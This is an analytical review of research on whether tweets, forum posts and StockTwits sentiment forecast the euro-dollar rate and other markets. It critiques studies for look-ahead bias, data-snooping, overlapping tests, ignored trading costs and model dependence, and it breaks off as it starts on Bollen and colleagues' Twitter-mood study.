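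The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the MSFE, was 0.00186 dollars for the random walk and 0.00181 for the best ARX model. Papaioannou and colleagues also compared the models on hourly returns, to remove the effect of trends in the price. The errors were 0.1405 per cent for the random walk, 0.1372 for the best ARX and 0.1361 for the best network. They found no significant difference between the models, but they used an analysis of variance on the average errors, which is the wrong test because two models can both have errors that average zero even when one is much more accurate. A Diebold-Mariano test would have been appropriate.

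The gap is large for this field. The best ARX cut the squared error on hourly returns by 4.6 per cent, and a daily forecast needs to explain only 0.4 per cent of the variance to support a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.

Papaioannou and colleagues put more weight on direction. Their best ARX model correctly predicted the sign of the next hour's return 59.6 per cent of the time, and their best network about 60 per cent, against about 53 per cent for the random walk. They do not explain how they scored the random walk, which forecasts no direction if it has no drift. For forecasts two or four hours ahead, the hit rates dropped to around 50 per cent.

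A hit rate of 59.6 per cent every hour would be very profitable before costs. The mean absolute error of a no-change forecast is the average size of the hourly move, which was about 0.1 per cent. A trader who bets the same amount each hour would therefore earn about 0.019 per cent an hour before costs, if her mistakes are unrelated to the size of the move. The standard deviation of the hourly change was about 0.14 per cent, so her hourly Sharpe ratio would be about 0.14. With about 6,000 hours in a trading year, her yearly ratio would be more than 10.

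Trading costs, which the study leaves out, might explain how such a signal could persist. If the signal changes direction in half of all hours, a cost of 0.01 per cent per trade would remove about half of the gain, and 0.02 per cent would remove all of it.

Luck in choosing the model might also explain the hit rate of 59.6 per cent. Papaioannou and colleagues tried 100 combinations of lags for each type of model and reported the ones that did best on the test data. If they had prices for all 24 hours of the day, the test covered about 520 hours, and the standard error of a hit rate is 2.2 percentage points. The best of 100 unrelated models with no forecasting ability would then score about 55.5 per cent on average. Papaioannou and colleagues also compared their best models with 5,000 randomly perturbed versions of the test data, and the real hit rates were higher than any of the random ones.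 Selection alone therefore probably doesn't account for the whole result, unless a model with no forecasting ability would score 53 per cent rather than 50.

A more serious doubt is whether the model used only tweets that a forecaster would have had in time. In the ARX equation, a forecast of the 2 pm rate uses tweets from the fifty minutes before 1 pm. But according to the description of the data, the researchers predicted an hour's closing rate by averaging tweets from the first fifty minutes of that same hour, for example from 1.01 to 1.51 pm. If so, the model used orders that traders had placed while the rate was already moving, whereas the random walk used only the 1 pm rate.

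Such a head start could easily produce a hit rate of 60 per cent. If the rate follows a random walk, an average of exact market prices over those fifty minutes gives the direction of the full hour's change about 79 per cent of the time. Target prices are a much less precise record of the market, but they would need to keep only part of that information to reach 60 per cent. Look-ahead bias and a signal that traders absorb within the hour would both cause the fall to 50 per cent at longer horizons, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is correct.

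Another, smaller leak affects three of the 54 trading days, when the search tool returned too few tweets. The researchers filled the gaps with random draws centred on that day's average target price. Because the average covers the whole day, the morning's signal contains a little information from the afternoon.

Papaioannou and colleagues also simulated a trader who buys when the forecast is above the average of recent prices and sells when it is below. The trader lost money with the random walk forecasts and made money with some of the models that used tweets. But these simulations used price levels, and the researchers attributed the gains at that stage to the trend in the rate. They also acknowledged that their data covered only a short, calm period and that they had not assessed risk.

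### Words from the euro crisis

Janetzko used daily closing rates and counted words instead of orders. He conjectured that the euro is weak when people discuss the euro crisis intensely, and that counts of the right words would therefore help to forecast the rate.

Janetzko found the words by retelling the euro crisis as a folktale. Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar of folklore, had shown that folktales share a fixed sequence of events, such as a ban, its violation and an act of villainy. In Janetzko's version, for example, the ban was the Maastricht treaty's limit on budget deficits, and the violators were the member states that exceeded it. This gave him 65 terms. In December 2011 he asked five computer science students in Dublin to add more, which brought the list to 594. He then used Topsy, a reseller of Twitter data, to count the daily tweets that used each term in connection with the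 euro crisis from 1 January 2012 to 27 September 2013. He completed the list before these tweets were posted, which rules out one common form of overfitting, choosing words because they fit the test data.

It is less clear how he reduced 594 terms to 17. One step removed terms whose counts hardly varied, usually because few people used them, and his table of steps attributes the whole reduction to this kind of preparation. Removing terms this way would be harmless because it ignores the exchange rate. But he says the next step compares the forecast errors of all 594 terms with those of the random walk, and in the abstract he also describes choosing terms by their forecast errors. If forecasting success played any part in the reduction, he in effect tested hundreds of terms, and the two winners, "risk" and "SP" (for Standard & Poor's, the credit rating agency), are much more likely to have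 succeeded by chance than a list of 17 suggests.

#### A victory that random numbers shared

Janetzko first compared how well the models fitted past data, using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. Both reward a close fit and penalize each additional coefficient, and lower scores are better. The random walk's Akaike score was 352 points above that of the best model in the study, while every regARIMA model was within 5.3 points of the best. The Bayesian criterion, which has the heavier penalty, gave nearly the same results.

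The noise covariate scored 1.2 and came second out of 18, behind only "debt". A model that contained random numbers beat the random walk by about 350 points, so the tweets cannot explain the win. The cause has to be something that all the regARIMA models share, such as the ARIMA part or the way the routine prepared the data.

The margin is suspiciously large. If these are ordinary Akaike scores, a gap of 350 points over windows that average 465 days means that the regARIMA models' errors had about half the variance of the random walk's. No known model explains half of the daily variation in the euro-dollar rate from its own past. The scores may not be comparable, because the routine could difference the series more times in some models than in others, and information criteria are not valid across such models. The treatment of weekends is another possible cause.

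Janetzko has 636 observations, as many as there are calendar days in his period, and 181 of those days were Saturdays or Sundays, when the main currency market is mostly closed. He does not explain what the series contains on weekends. If it repeats Friday's rate, the random walk is exactly right on every Saturday and Sunday, which gives it an advantage over the models that use tweets. If the data supplier filled the gap with a straight line from Friday to Monday, Saturday's figure contains a third of the change to Monday, and any model with an ARIMA part can forecast the other two thirds. This would help every regARIMA model, including the one with random numbers.

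#### Nineteen windows out of thirty-two

Janetzko tested the models out of sample by refitting each one on a rolling window and forecasting the next day's rate. He repeated the test with 32 window lengths, from 310 to 620 days. Averaged over all of them, the terms "risk", "Italy" and "SP" gave the lowest errors. The noise covariate, a series of random numbers, came fourth, ahead of the other 14 terms.

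Three of the 17 terms beat the single noise covariate, but at least three would do so 83 per cent of the time even if none of the terms had any forecasting value. The out-of-sample and in-sample rankings also disagreed. "Risk" was the best forecaster out of sample but came last of all 18 covariates on the Bayesian criterion in sample, while "debt" ranked first in sample but was not among the three terms that beat the noise.

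Janetzko's main result is a count. "Risk" and "SP" each beat the benchmarks on MSFE in 19 of the 32 races, or 59 per cent. By his description a win means beating both the random walk and the noise covariate, although the notes to his detailed results mention only the random walk. The wins were not spread evenly over the window lengths:

| Length of window (days) | Number of races | Forecasts in each race | Wins for "risk" | Wins for "SP" |
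|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 to 410 | 11 | 322 to 222 | 11 | 9 |
| 420 to 480 | 7 | 212 to 152 | 0 | 1 |
| 490 to 560 | 8 | 142 to 72 | 5 | 6 |
| 570 to 620 | 6 | 62 to 12 | 3 | 3 |

The races overlap almost completely. Janetzko made 322 forecasts with a window of 310 days and 312 with a window of 320 days, and all 312 were for days already covered by the first race. A term that does well in one race will nearly always do well in the other, which is why the wins and losses come in long runs. The 32 races therefore contain little more information than one or two separate tests. Even 32 independent tosses of a fair coin would give 19 or more heads about 19 per cent of the time. The vote also gives a race with 12 forecasts the same weight as one with 322.

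The dates of the forecasts may explain the runs. A race with a short window starts early, so the races that "risk" won with windows of 310 to 410 days include forecasts for the winter of 2012 to 2013, while the seven that it lost begin in late February 2013 or later. Perhaps the word was useful for a few months and then stopped being useful, as Janetzko expected of any single term. However, the races differ in window length as well as in dates.

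#### Which day's tweets?

Janetzko doesn't mention forecasting the next day's tweet count for his regARIMA equation, or using an earlier day's count instead. In his abstract, he calls the results "ex post forecasts", which economists commonly use to mean forecasts that rely on the actual later values of the outside variables. On the plainest reading, then, he used each day's tweets to forecast that same day's closing rate.

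Other passages suggest the opposite. He describes one-step-ahead forecasts, made at time t for a rate at time t + 1, and "ex post" could mean only that he made them after the period was over. The paper does not contain enough detail to decide between the two readings.

If he did use same-day counts, his result has no bearing on the EMH. An efficient market would produce it too, because bad news from Spain moves the euro and prompts tweets about risk on the same afternoon. The tweets' poor performance would also be more striking, since 14 of the 17 terms did worse than random numbers even with information from the day being forecast.

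#### The checks Janetzko made and those he left out

He reports neither a Clark-West nor a Diebold-Mariano test, and he does not correct for the number of terms he tried. He does apply the Bonferroni correction to checks for leftover patterns in the models' errors. For "SP", 17 of the 32 races failed the check for autocorrelation, meaning that one day's error helped to predict the next, but only two failed after the correction. Because a failure in these checks counts against the model, a stricter threshold makes the model look better.

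The results of that check are also identical to three decimal places for "risk" and "SP" at every window length. Two models with different tweet counts are very unlikely to produce the same 32 figures, so there was probably a copying or programming error. The error may not have affected the forecasts themselves.

Janetzko also reports no trading return, and a count of wins can't be converted into one, because a term could win 19 races narrowly and lose 13 by a wide margin.

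His case is otherwise reasonable. He used the random walk without drift, the hardest benchmark in exchange-rate research, and reported all 32 window lengths rather than only the best. He left out the Clark-West correction, which would have favored his hypothesis, so a term that beats the random walk without it has passed a demanding test, provided its timing is right. He also argued that "risk" and "SP" are more promising than politicians' names, which come and go with elections. He was unusual in using a noise covariate as a second benchmark, and the case for doing so has held up better than his claim about the two words.

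Janetzko (2014) published the article in the journal *Netnomics* under a new title, *Predictive modeling in turbulent times*. Its abstract describes the same period, the same 594 and 17 terms and the same two winners. It still calls the forecasts "ex post" and again claims to challenge the semi-strong EMH.

Janetzko saw the work of Papaioannou and colleagues as confirmation, since the two studies agreed despite their different methods. The agreement is weak, however, because one study used hourly target prices and the other used daily word counts, so neither repeated the other's signal. Both studies made many attempts, found a small gain for the best of them, and left doubt over whether the signal came before the price.

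### Four currencies in one year

Plakandaras, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2015), in *Market sentiment and exchange rate directional forecasting*, used posts from StockTwits, which asks investors to state whether they expect a price to rise or fall. Sentiment therefore did not have to be inferred from a post's wording. They collected daily sentiment and exchange rates for four currencies against the dollar during 2013, and used standard statistical models and machine learning to forecast the direction of each rate out of sample. They reject the EMH "even in its weak form" for all four, and conclude that sentiment can add to the information that economic theory suggests using.

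Showing that posts help to forecast exchange rates does not require rejecting the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis. If past exchange rates alone helped to forecast future ones in 2013, a model with past rates and sentiment could beat the random walk even if sentiment contributed nothing. Testing whether the posts matter requires comparing the full model with the same model without the posts.

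A year of daily data is also a short sample for testing forecasts of direction. Holding out a fifth of 2013, or about 50 trading days, would have given the hit rate a standard error of 7 percentage points, and random guessing would score above 57 per cent about one time in six. Four currencies do not provide four times as much evidence, because all four rates move when the dollar does.

Crone and Koeppel (2014) used neural networks and end-of-day prices to test how well sentiment indicators forecast the Australian dollar's exchange rate against the US dollar. Janetzko and three co-authors later reported that this study and the two earlier euro-dollar studies got more than half of their out-of-sample forecasts right. That is an easy standard to meet, since random guessing would meet it about half the time.

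### Tweets against forums, with a random rival

That later paper was *Breakdown*, a conference paper by Janetzko, Krauss and colleagues (2017). They compared several kinds of source in one framework because earlier studies had each used a different site, period and method. Nann, a co-author, reprinted the full text in his dissertation, *Predictive Analytics on Emotional Data Mined from Digital Social Networks* (2020).

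The data cover a much longer period than in the earlier races, from 19 June 2012 to 12 November 2015. They include about 11 million tweets, 415,000 posts from the currency forum Forex Factory, 137,000 StockTwits messages and 12,000 items from the news site MarketWatch. A classifier labelled every message positive, negative or neutral, and the team counted each label by source for every ten minutes. They dropped the news items before the trading test because there were too few, but the paper still concludes that tweets forecast better than news.

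They measured trading returns instead of forecast errors. Their rule compares the number of messages in the current ten minutes with the average of two earlier ten-minute periods, then buys or sells the euro. Their two descriptions of the rule contradict each other. In the formal definition, the trader buys when the count has risen, but in the discussion of the results, she buys when the count is low.

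As a control, Janetzko and colleagues built a random index by reshuffling values from all twelve counts. The strategy based on negative StockTwits messages returned 37.4 per cent over the whole period, and the one based on positive messages returned 31.8 per cent. The random index came third with 16.5 per cent, ahead of the other seven. The researchers inferred that StockTwits has predictive value, which they attributed to its users' expertise. They also inferred that the falling euro could not explain the result, and that sell signals were more valuable than buy signals.

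For each index, dividing the reported total return from buying by the average return per ten-minute period gives the number of periods. When the index was based on negative StockTwits messages, the trader held euros in about 12,200 periods and bet against the euro in about 112,000, or 90 per cent of the time. This is probably because StockTwits had on average only 0.16 negative messages about the euro-dollar rate every ten minutes. The count therefore usually stayed at zero from one period to the next, and the rule seems to have treated no change as a signal to sell.

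The euro lost value over these years. By the paper's method of adding up returns, betting against it throughout would have earned 16.1 per cent, almost exactly what the random index earned. That constant bet is a better benchmark than the paper's, which is holding euros as they fell.

Another fair comparison is a trader who holds euros for the same share of the time as the strategy, but at random moments. She would expect to earn 16.1 per cent times one minus twice that share:

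| Messages counted | Return in the paper | Share of time holding euros | Expected return if those moments were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockTwits, negative | 37.4% | 10% | 13% |
| StockTwits, positive | 31.8% | 11% | 12% |
| Twitter, neutral | 13.3% | 46% | 1% |
| Forex Factory, neutral | 10.7% | 25% | 8% |
| Forex Factory, negative | 1.6% | 19% | 10% |
| Forex Factory, positive | −4.9% | 23% | 9% |
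| StockTwits, neutral | −14.5% | 19% | 10% |
| Twitter, positive | −17.5% | 42% | 3% |
| Twitter, negative | −18.7% | 39% | 3% |

Four of the nine strategies did better than random timing and five did worse. The best returned 37.4 per cent. If the euro-dollar rate moves by 0.57 per cent a day, the return from random timing at that share has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the best strategy was about two and a half standard deviations above the random-timing average. That would be fairly strong evidence for a single strategy chosen in advance. But the best of nine worthless strategies would do as well about 6 per cent of the time, if they were independent.

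This calculation still leaves out the search over window lengths. Janetzko and colleagues tested each index with "a number of model variations", ranked the results by return and found that the shortest window did best. They described this as an exploratory exercise to generate hypotheses. The same data could not also confirm those hypotheses, and the researchers set aside no final period for testing.

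The returns from sell signals have a simpler explanation. Sales produced about two thirds of the best strategy's return because the trader was selling nine tenths of the time while the euro fell. Janetzko and colleagues rejected this explanation because, they said, selling had done only slightly better than buying with the random index. But in their own results, selling with the random index returned 16.3 per cent and buying returned 0.2 per cent.

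The results for the three StockTwits counts are also hard to interpret. The same rule made money on positive messages and on negative ones, so its profits cannot have come from tracking investors' mood. If they had come from tracking attention, the rule should also have made money on neutral messages, but it lost 14.5 per cent on them.

Look-ahead bias may also have affected these results. The rule uses the number of messages in a ten-minute period, which is known only when the period ends, but the paper counts the change in the rate during that same period as the trader's return. If the euro jumps and traders rush to comment, the rule would appear to have bought just before the jump. Testing the rule with a ten-minute delay between signal and trade would have shown whether this bias mattered.

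The returns also leave out trading costs, which are decisive when positions change this often. The count is usually zero, so it rises above its level of twenty minutes earlier only briefly. If each spell of holding euros lasted two periods, the trader had about 6,100 spells. In each one she switches from a bet against the euro to a bet on it and back again, which means trading four times the size of her position. At 0.01 per cent of the amount traded, the costs add up to 244 per cent of the position, more than six times the profit. She would make a profit only if trading cost less than about 0.0015 per cent.

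Some of the authors had a commercial interest in the result. Nann writes in his dissertation that StockPulse, a company that sells social media analysis to banks and hedge funds, grew out of the research collected there. StockPulse describes the conference paper to prospective clients with the words "demonstrates viable trading model", but the paper's stated aim is to compare sources, not to achieve a record return.

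### Choosing whom to follow

Treating all messages from a site alike may waste information, because a few users might forecast well and many badly. In a master's thesis, *Analysis of Relations Between Currency Market and Social Networks*, Gabrovsek (2021) examined three years of euro-dollar tweets with an event study and divided the users who posted them into groups. Some groups forecast movements in the rate better than others, and some groups did better than professional analysts.

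Analysts are easier to beat than the random walk. Nolte and Pohlmeier, whom Papaioannou and colleagues cite, found no evidence that a survey of financial experts improved exchange-rate forecasts. Some groups will also do better than others in any sample, even if nobody can forecast, so a researcher would have to test the best group on tweets that weren't used to choose it.

The timing problem is easier to solve. Gholampour and van Wincoop downloaded euro-dollar tweets in real time, every thirty minutes, so there is a record of what had been posted at each moment. They reported in a VoxEU column that the tweets predicted the direction of the exchange rate to a statistically significant degree, but not the size of its changes.

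## Euro-dollar opinions read through a model of traders

Gholampour and van Wincoop collected tweets in real time, which largely solves the timing problem, but their data cover only two and a half years, too short a period to separate a good trading signal from a worthless one. In a 2017 working paper, they tried to get around this by estimating a model of the traders behind the tweets. They used patterns of agreement, disagreement and changes of mind to estimate what the traders' opinions should earn in the long run. The model gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.68, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.59 to 1.78. The trading record alone had given 1.09, with an interval from −0.09 to 2.27. Nearly all of the added precision comes from the model's assumptions.

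### Scoring the opinions

The dataset consists of 268,770 tweets mentioning "EURUSD", collected between 9 October 2013 and 11 March 2016. Most of these reported a move that had already happened or advertised a website. Only 27,557, about a tenth, expressed an opinion on where the rate was going. These came from 6,236 accounts, and if an account posted several opinions in a day, only the last one counted.

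A tweet scored +1 if its author expected the euro to rise against the dollar, −1 if the author expected a fall, and 0 if the author was undecided. General-purpose dictionaries handle traders' language badly, so Gholampour and van Wincoop wrote their own lexicon of word combinations. "Higher high" describes an upward trend on a price chart and "lower high" a downward one, so the word "high" alone does not show which direction the author expects. "Bullish" makes a tweet positive unless a word such as "missing" or "lack" also appears. They revised the lexicon until a manual check of 5,000 tweets found very few errors. A trader in 2013 would not have had this lexicon, but they did not use the exchange rate to write it, so the risk of look-ahead bias seems small.

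They then split the tweets into two groups at a threshold of 500 followers, reasoning that people with more followers might be better informed. The large accounts typically belonged to brokers, technical analysts and financial commentators. Each group posted about 21 or 22 opinions a day, and a group's sentiment index is its average score for the day.

### What the tweets show without the model

Gholampour and van Wincoop checked whether the euro moved as each tweet predicted over the next 20, 40 and 60 trading days. They subtracted the share of wrong calls from the share of right ones, counting neutral tweets as neither. The large accounts scored 2.2, 5.2 and 2.7 percentage points. Over 40 days, about 54 per cent of their tweets that took a side were right. The small accounts scored slightly below zero at all three horizons.

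They compared these scores with simulated guessing, which had a standard error of 0.68 points. The 40-day score of 5.2 points was 7.6 standard errors above zero, and they called this strong evidence that the tweets of the large accounts contain information. But 0.68 is roughly the standard error for 13,000 unrelated guesses. Tweets from the same day are scored against the same later move in the exchange rate, and the next day's 40-day window shares 39 days with it. The whole sample contains only about 16 separate two-month periods. Their own model allows for the overlap, and in its simulations the same score has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. That puts the score about one standard deviation above zero, so the significance of the result for direction in their VoxEU column largely disappears.

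The euro also fell by 21 per cent over the period, and the large accounts posted somewhat more negative than positive opinions. Such a constant lean scores points without any skill. If negative tweets outnumbered positive ones by 5 percentage points, and the euro fell in 65 per cent of the 40-day windows, the lean alone would add 1.5 points.

In regressions, the sentiment indexes did not predict the exchange rate's moves over the next one, 20, 40 or 60 days in a way that a trader could use. The only statistically significant result had the wrong sign: the euro tended to move against the small accounts' recent opinions the next day. With 16 regressions, a result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

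The trading strategy holds euros in proportion to the day's index, funded with borrowed dollars, and bets against the euro when the index is negative. Applied to the small accounts' opinions, it had a Sharpe ratio of −0.19, with an interval from −1.41 to 1.03. The ratio for the large accounts was 1.09, but betting against the euro every day would have given a ratio of about 0.9. Nearly all of the euro's fall came before the last 270 days of the sample, and the rate hardly changed during those days. In an October 2016 draft, Gholampour and van Wincoop tested a related strategy whose ratio for the large accounts was 2.86 in the first half of the sample and 0.50 in the second. Some of the profit may therefore have come from following one long trend.

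### How the model works

Standard exchange-rate models assume that investors all have the same information, know perfectly how the economy works and use everything they know at all times, according to *Modeling Exchange Rates with Incomplete Information* (Bacchetta and van Wincoop, 2012). An earlier paper, *Can Information Heterogeneity Explain the Exchange Rate Determination Puzzle?* (Bacchetta and van Wincoop, 2006), dropped the assumption of identical information. It uses a noisy rational expectations model, in which traders draw the best conclusions they can from what they know, including the price, while random trading keeps the price from revealing everything. Traders pay for information in the Grossman and Stiglitz model, which is of the same type, but in the 2006 model everyone receives some for free, and no two people receive exactly the same information.

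The exchange rate depends on a "fundamental", f, which compares the money supplies and output of the two economies. Everyone knows the current value of f, but the rate depends mostly on how traders expect f to change, as in Engel and West's explanation of why exchange rates nearly follow a random walk.

Each day, every trader receives a private signal about its value 40 trading days ahead:

signal = fₜ₊₄₀ + error.

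The signal might come from the trader's own research or from an article that others missed. The errors differ between traders and average out to zero, so anyone who could collect all the signals would know the future fundamental exactly.

Traders then decide how many euros to hold:

holding = expected return / (risk aversion × variance of the return) − hedging need.

Traders' hedging needs are unrelated to expected returns. A trader whose salary rises when the euro does, for example, might sell euros to reduce her risk. Traders know their own hedging needs but not the total, and this hidden total is the noise. When the euro rises, they cannot tell whether many people had good news about Europe or many needed to hedge. A rational trader therefore gives some weight to the price and some to her own signals. As a result, private information enters the exchange rate only partly and gradually,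 and opinions can forecast the rest of the adjustment. They can also forecast recoveries, because traders turn optimistic when hedging pushes the euro below its value.

Gholampour and van Wincoop changed this model in one way, by dividing the traders into two groups, one with smaller signal errors than the other. To connect the traders to the tweets, they scored each trader +1 if she expected the euro to rise by more than a cutoff over the next 40 days, −1 if she expected it to fall by more than that, and 0 otherwise. They set the cutoffs so that the share of neutral scores matched the share in the tweets, which was 33 per cent for the large accounts and 29 per cent for the small ones.

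The model has six unknown quantities: the size of each group's signal errors, the size and persistence of the noise, the persistence of changes in the fundamental, and the share of the market held by better-informed traders. Gholampour and van Wincoop estimated them with the simulated method of moments. They summarized the data in 24 statistics, or moments, such as how much each index varies, how much people disagree, how opinions relate to later returns, and how volatile the exchange rate is. They then simulated 1,000 histories of 633 days, averaged the same moments across them, and adjusted the unknown quantities until the gaps between model and data were as small as possible.

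### What disagreement reveals

Fourteen of the 24 features measure how well opinions forecast later moves in the exchange rate. Gholampour and van Wincoop argue that the most useful information comes from the other ten, especially disagreement.

If private signals are worthless, traders ignore them and rely on public information, so they all expect the same thing. If the signals are perfect, traders also agree, because everyone knows the truth. Disagreement is greatest in between, when signals are good enough to follow but poor enough to differ from one trader to the next. The amount of disagreement therefore indicates how good the signals are.

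The variance of the index contains much the same information. The cutoffs fix how often each score occurs, so they also nearly fix the total variation in a group's scores. This variation consists of differences between people on the same day and changes in the average opinion from day to day, so when a group's members disagree less, their average opinion must change more.

The small accounts disagreed more than the large ones, with an average daily variance of 0.636 against 0.563. In the model, with the other quantities at their estimated values, this happens only if the small accounts' signal error is between 0.036 and 0.18. Their estimated error is 0.103, against 0.036 for the large accounts. The correlation of 0.44 between the two groups' indexes also suggests that users with small accounts knew something, since uninformed opinions would correlate less with well-informed ones.

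| Feature | Large accounts, data | Large accounts, model | Small accounts, data | Small accounts, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the daily index | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| Disagreement within a day | 0.563 | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.637 |
| Correlation with the next day's return | 0.055 | 0.108 | −0.022 | 0.044 |
| Correlation with the next 40 days' return | 0.111 | 0.086 | −0.059 | 0.018 |
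| Correlation with the same week's return | 0.266 | 0.102 | −0.011 | 0.093 |

The model matches the variance and disagreement closely but does less well on the relation between opinions and returns. For the small accounts, all four correlations with later returns are negative in the data and positive in the model.

The estimates also imply that commentators on Twitter know a great deal about future money and output. The fundamental in the fitted model moves by 0.57 per cent a day, so its value 40 trading days ahead is uncertain by about 3.6 per cent, the same size as the large accounts' signal error. One signal would therefore remove about half of the variance in a trader's forecast of money and output two months ahead, and she receives a new signal every day. None of the 24 features uses data on money or output, so the estimation does not test whether this is realistic.

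### From 1.09 to 1.68

Gholampour and van Wincoop simulated the trading strategy in the estimated model for 200 years, long enough that luck hardly affects the result. The remaining uncertainty is in the estimates, so they drew 1,000 sets of plausible values and repeated the simulation for each. The average Sharpe ratio was 1.68 for the large accounts and 0.77 for the small ones.

The standard error of the 1.68 is 0.05. Reaching that precision from trading returns alone would take about 400 years of data, so figures from real trading are much less precise. In their column, Gholampour and van Wincoop compare 1.68 with an average of 0.44 for the carry trade (borrowing in low-interest currencies and lending in high-interest ones). The 0.44 comes from 33 years of actual returns on 20 currencies.

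The model's Sharpe ratio is higher than the measured one because opinions correlate more strongly with the next day's return in the model than in the data. The yearly ratio for a strategy like this is roughly the daily correlation times 15.8, so the model's correlation of 0.108 gives 1.7 and the measured 0.055 gives about 0.9. The remaining 0.2 of the measured 1.09 probably comes from interest and from the large accounts' bearish lean while the euro was falling.

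### Can the model bear the weight?

Gholampour and van Wincoop acknowledge that their conclusions depend critically on the model being right. They tested it by adding up the squared gaps between model and data, each measured in standard deviations. The total was 16.1. A correct model would produce a total at least that large 52 per cent of the time, so they could not reject the model.

This is weak support, because the features that matter most for forecasting are so noisy over 633 days that many different models would pass the test. In the simulated histories, the correlation between the large accounts' opinions and the next 40 days' return ranges from about −0.2 to 0.4. The test also treats the 24 features as unrelated, although returns over the next 20, 40 and 60 days overlap.

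The October 2016 draft used the same tweets as the 2017 paper but a slightly different list of features. Two of them, which measured how much disagreement varied from day to day, accounted for 17 of the 29.5 points of total misfit. Under the 2017 paper's test, a correct model would produce a misfit that large only about 3 per cent of the time. In the 2017 paper, Gholampour and van Wincoop replaced these two features with the correlations between opinions and the next day's return, and did not explain the change. The new features are reasonable, since the strategy trades daily, but the test the model passed was not demanding, because its two worst-fitting features had been removed.

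The estimated share of the market held by better-informed traders also rose from 0.03 per cent in the draft to 99.99 per cent in the 2017 paper. The Sharpe ratio for the large accounts rose from 0.68 to 1.68, partly because the draft's strategy placed a fixed bet for a month at a time, while the later one adjusted its position daily.

The 2017 paper also estimates the model without the eight correlations between opinions and later returns, so that the estimate relies mainly on disagreement and the other features of the data. For the large accounts, the model then implies a correlation of 0.30 between opinions and the next day's return, which would mean a Sharpe ratio above 4. The measured correlation is 0.055, about six standard errors lower. Gholampour and van Wincoop take this result as a sign that the strongest evidence of information lies outside the forecasting record. But it also suggests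 that the model greatly exaggerates how much forecasting ability goes with a given pattern of disagreement. Including the eight correlations, as the main estimate does, lowers the implied correlation to 0.108, still about twice the measured value.

In the same exercise, the better-informed share of the market fell from 99.99 per cent to 25 per cent, a change of 34 reported standard errors. If the model and its standard errors were right, leaving out some of the features should usually move an estimate by one or two standard errors. The printed formula for the standard errors may explain part of the problem, because it divides by the 633 days of the sample although its variances already describe whole 633-day histories. If Gholampour and van Wincoop used this formula, their standard errors are about 25 times too small, and the interval from 1.59 to 1.78 is too narrow even if the model's assumptions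 all hold.

Other reasonable choices within the model also move the result outside that interval. Tweets rarely give a time horizon, and the main estimate assumes one of 40 days. Assuming 10 days instead gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. Across all the variants the ratio ranges from 1.35 to 1.72, which is still high, but these variants share the same basic assumptions.

The most doubtful of these assumptions is probably that people's errors are unrelated. Twitter users read one another's posts. If the small accounts repeat what the large ones say, the two groups' opinions will be correlated even if the small accounts know nothing. Rumours could have the same effect, because everyone who believes a false rumour makes the same mistake, and averaging their opinions does not remove it. Roodbar, Metcalf and Casalin (2019), in *Trading European Central Bank rumours on the EUR-USD exchange rate market*,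 identified 63 rumours in 420 days about coming actions by the European Central Bank, and found that the euro-dollar rate became more volatile when they arrived.

### What the result would mean for the EMH

Traders in the model do not trade on tweets. They know the exchange rate, the fundamentals and their own signals, but not other traders' average opinion. If they could see that average, they would trade on it, and the exchange rate would move until most of the profit had gone. The 1.68 therefore measures the value of the pooled opinions to a single outsider who can see them and whose trades nobody copies.

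Anyone could see the opinions on Twitter. The semi-strong EMH implies that traders act on an opinion once it is public, but the model assumes that they do not. The model can help to estimate how much private information people had before they tweeted, but not whether the market ignored the tweets. Only the trading record provides evidence on that question, and its interval for the large accounts includes zero.

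If a Sharpe ratio of 1.68 were real, it would be hard to reconcile with even the version of the EMH that allows for the costs of information and trading. The tweets were free to download, and the euro-dollar market is among the cheapest to trade in. Gholampour and van Wincoop leave out trading costs, but including them would probably not overturn the result. Even if each day's index were unrelated to the last, a cost of 0.01 per cent of each trade would reduce 1.68 to about 1.4, and 1.09 to about 0.8. The speed of trading would matter more, because one day's opinions explain only 1.4 per cent of the variance of the next month's return in the model. A trader who acted on them and held her position for the month would have a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.4, similar to that of the carry trade.

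Some of the profit would also be a reward for risk. The model's traders dislike risk and buy from hedgers only at a price that compensates them for it. A high Sharpe ratio in one currency pair would be difficult to explain entirely as a reward for risk, but the joint-hypothesis problem remains.

### Later work

The journal version, *Exchange rate disconnect and private information* (Gholampour and van Wincoop, 2019), instead uses the estimated model to explain why exchange rates seem unrelated to the economy. It concludes that private information causes a real disconnect over short periods, while over long periods observed fundamentals drive most of the movement but are hard to detect in the data. The abstract mentions neither trading nor a Sharpe ratio.

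Gholampour's doctoral thesis, *Information Asymmetry and Expectations about Returns* (2016), extended the use of follower counts to the stock market. An index that gave more weight to accounts with more followers predicted the same day's market return, while one that weighted all accounts equally did not. This fits the idea that followers indicate quality, although popular accounts might instead be quicker to comment on a move under way.

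Other researchers have since found evidence on the model's central premise, that beliefs about the future economy move exchange rates. Chahrour, Cormun and colleagues (2024), in *Exchange Rate Disconnect Revisited*, traced several exchange-rate puzzles to imperfect news about future productivity. That news mostly concerned growth over the medium to long run, much longer than 40 trading days. Stavrakeva and Tang (2024), in *A Fundamental Connection*, found that economic news explains up to 65 per cent of quarterly exchange-rate movements, mainly because rates respond to old news. If so, tweets could forecast the euro without private information, by repeating public news that traders are slow to absorb.

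Gholampour and van Wincoop put their data and scripts online in April 2019, so others can check the standard errors and see how much of the profit came from the euro's long fall. No one appears to have published a test on tweets posted after March 2016. If the true Sharpe ratio were 1.68, a test on three years of new tweets would have about an 80 per cent chance of producing a ratio at least two standard errors above zero.

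## Public mood and the stock market as a whole

The best-known study of social media and share prices used tweets that were mostly not about markets. In *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) scored the mood of tweets from 2008 and used it to forecast the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. With the help of one mood, calmness, they correctly forecast the direction of the Dow on 13 of 15 days. A journal published the paper in 2011, and by April 2017 Google Scholar listed more than 2,500 citations of it.

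None of the exchange-rate studies comes close to that accuracy, and a replication suggests that the result depended on the choice of dates and scoring method. Researchers have since built market-wide indexes from posts about finance, and the effects they find are much smaller and therefore more credible.

### Calm tweets and the Dow

Bollen and colleagues started with 9.85 million public tweets from about 2.7 million users, posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept only tweets in which people described their own state, with phrases such as "I feel" or "I'm", and left out any with links.

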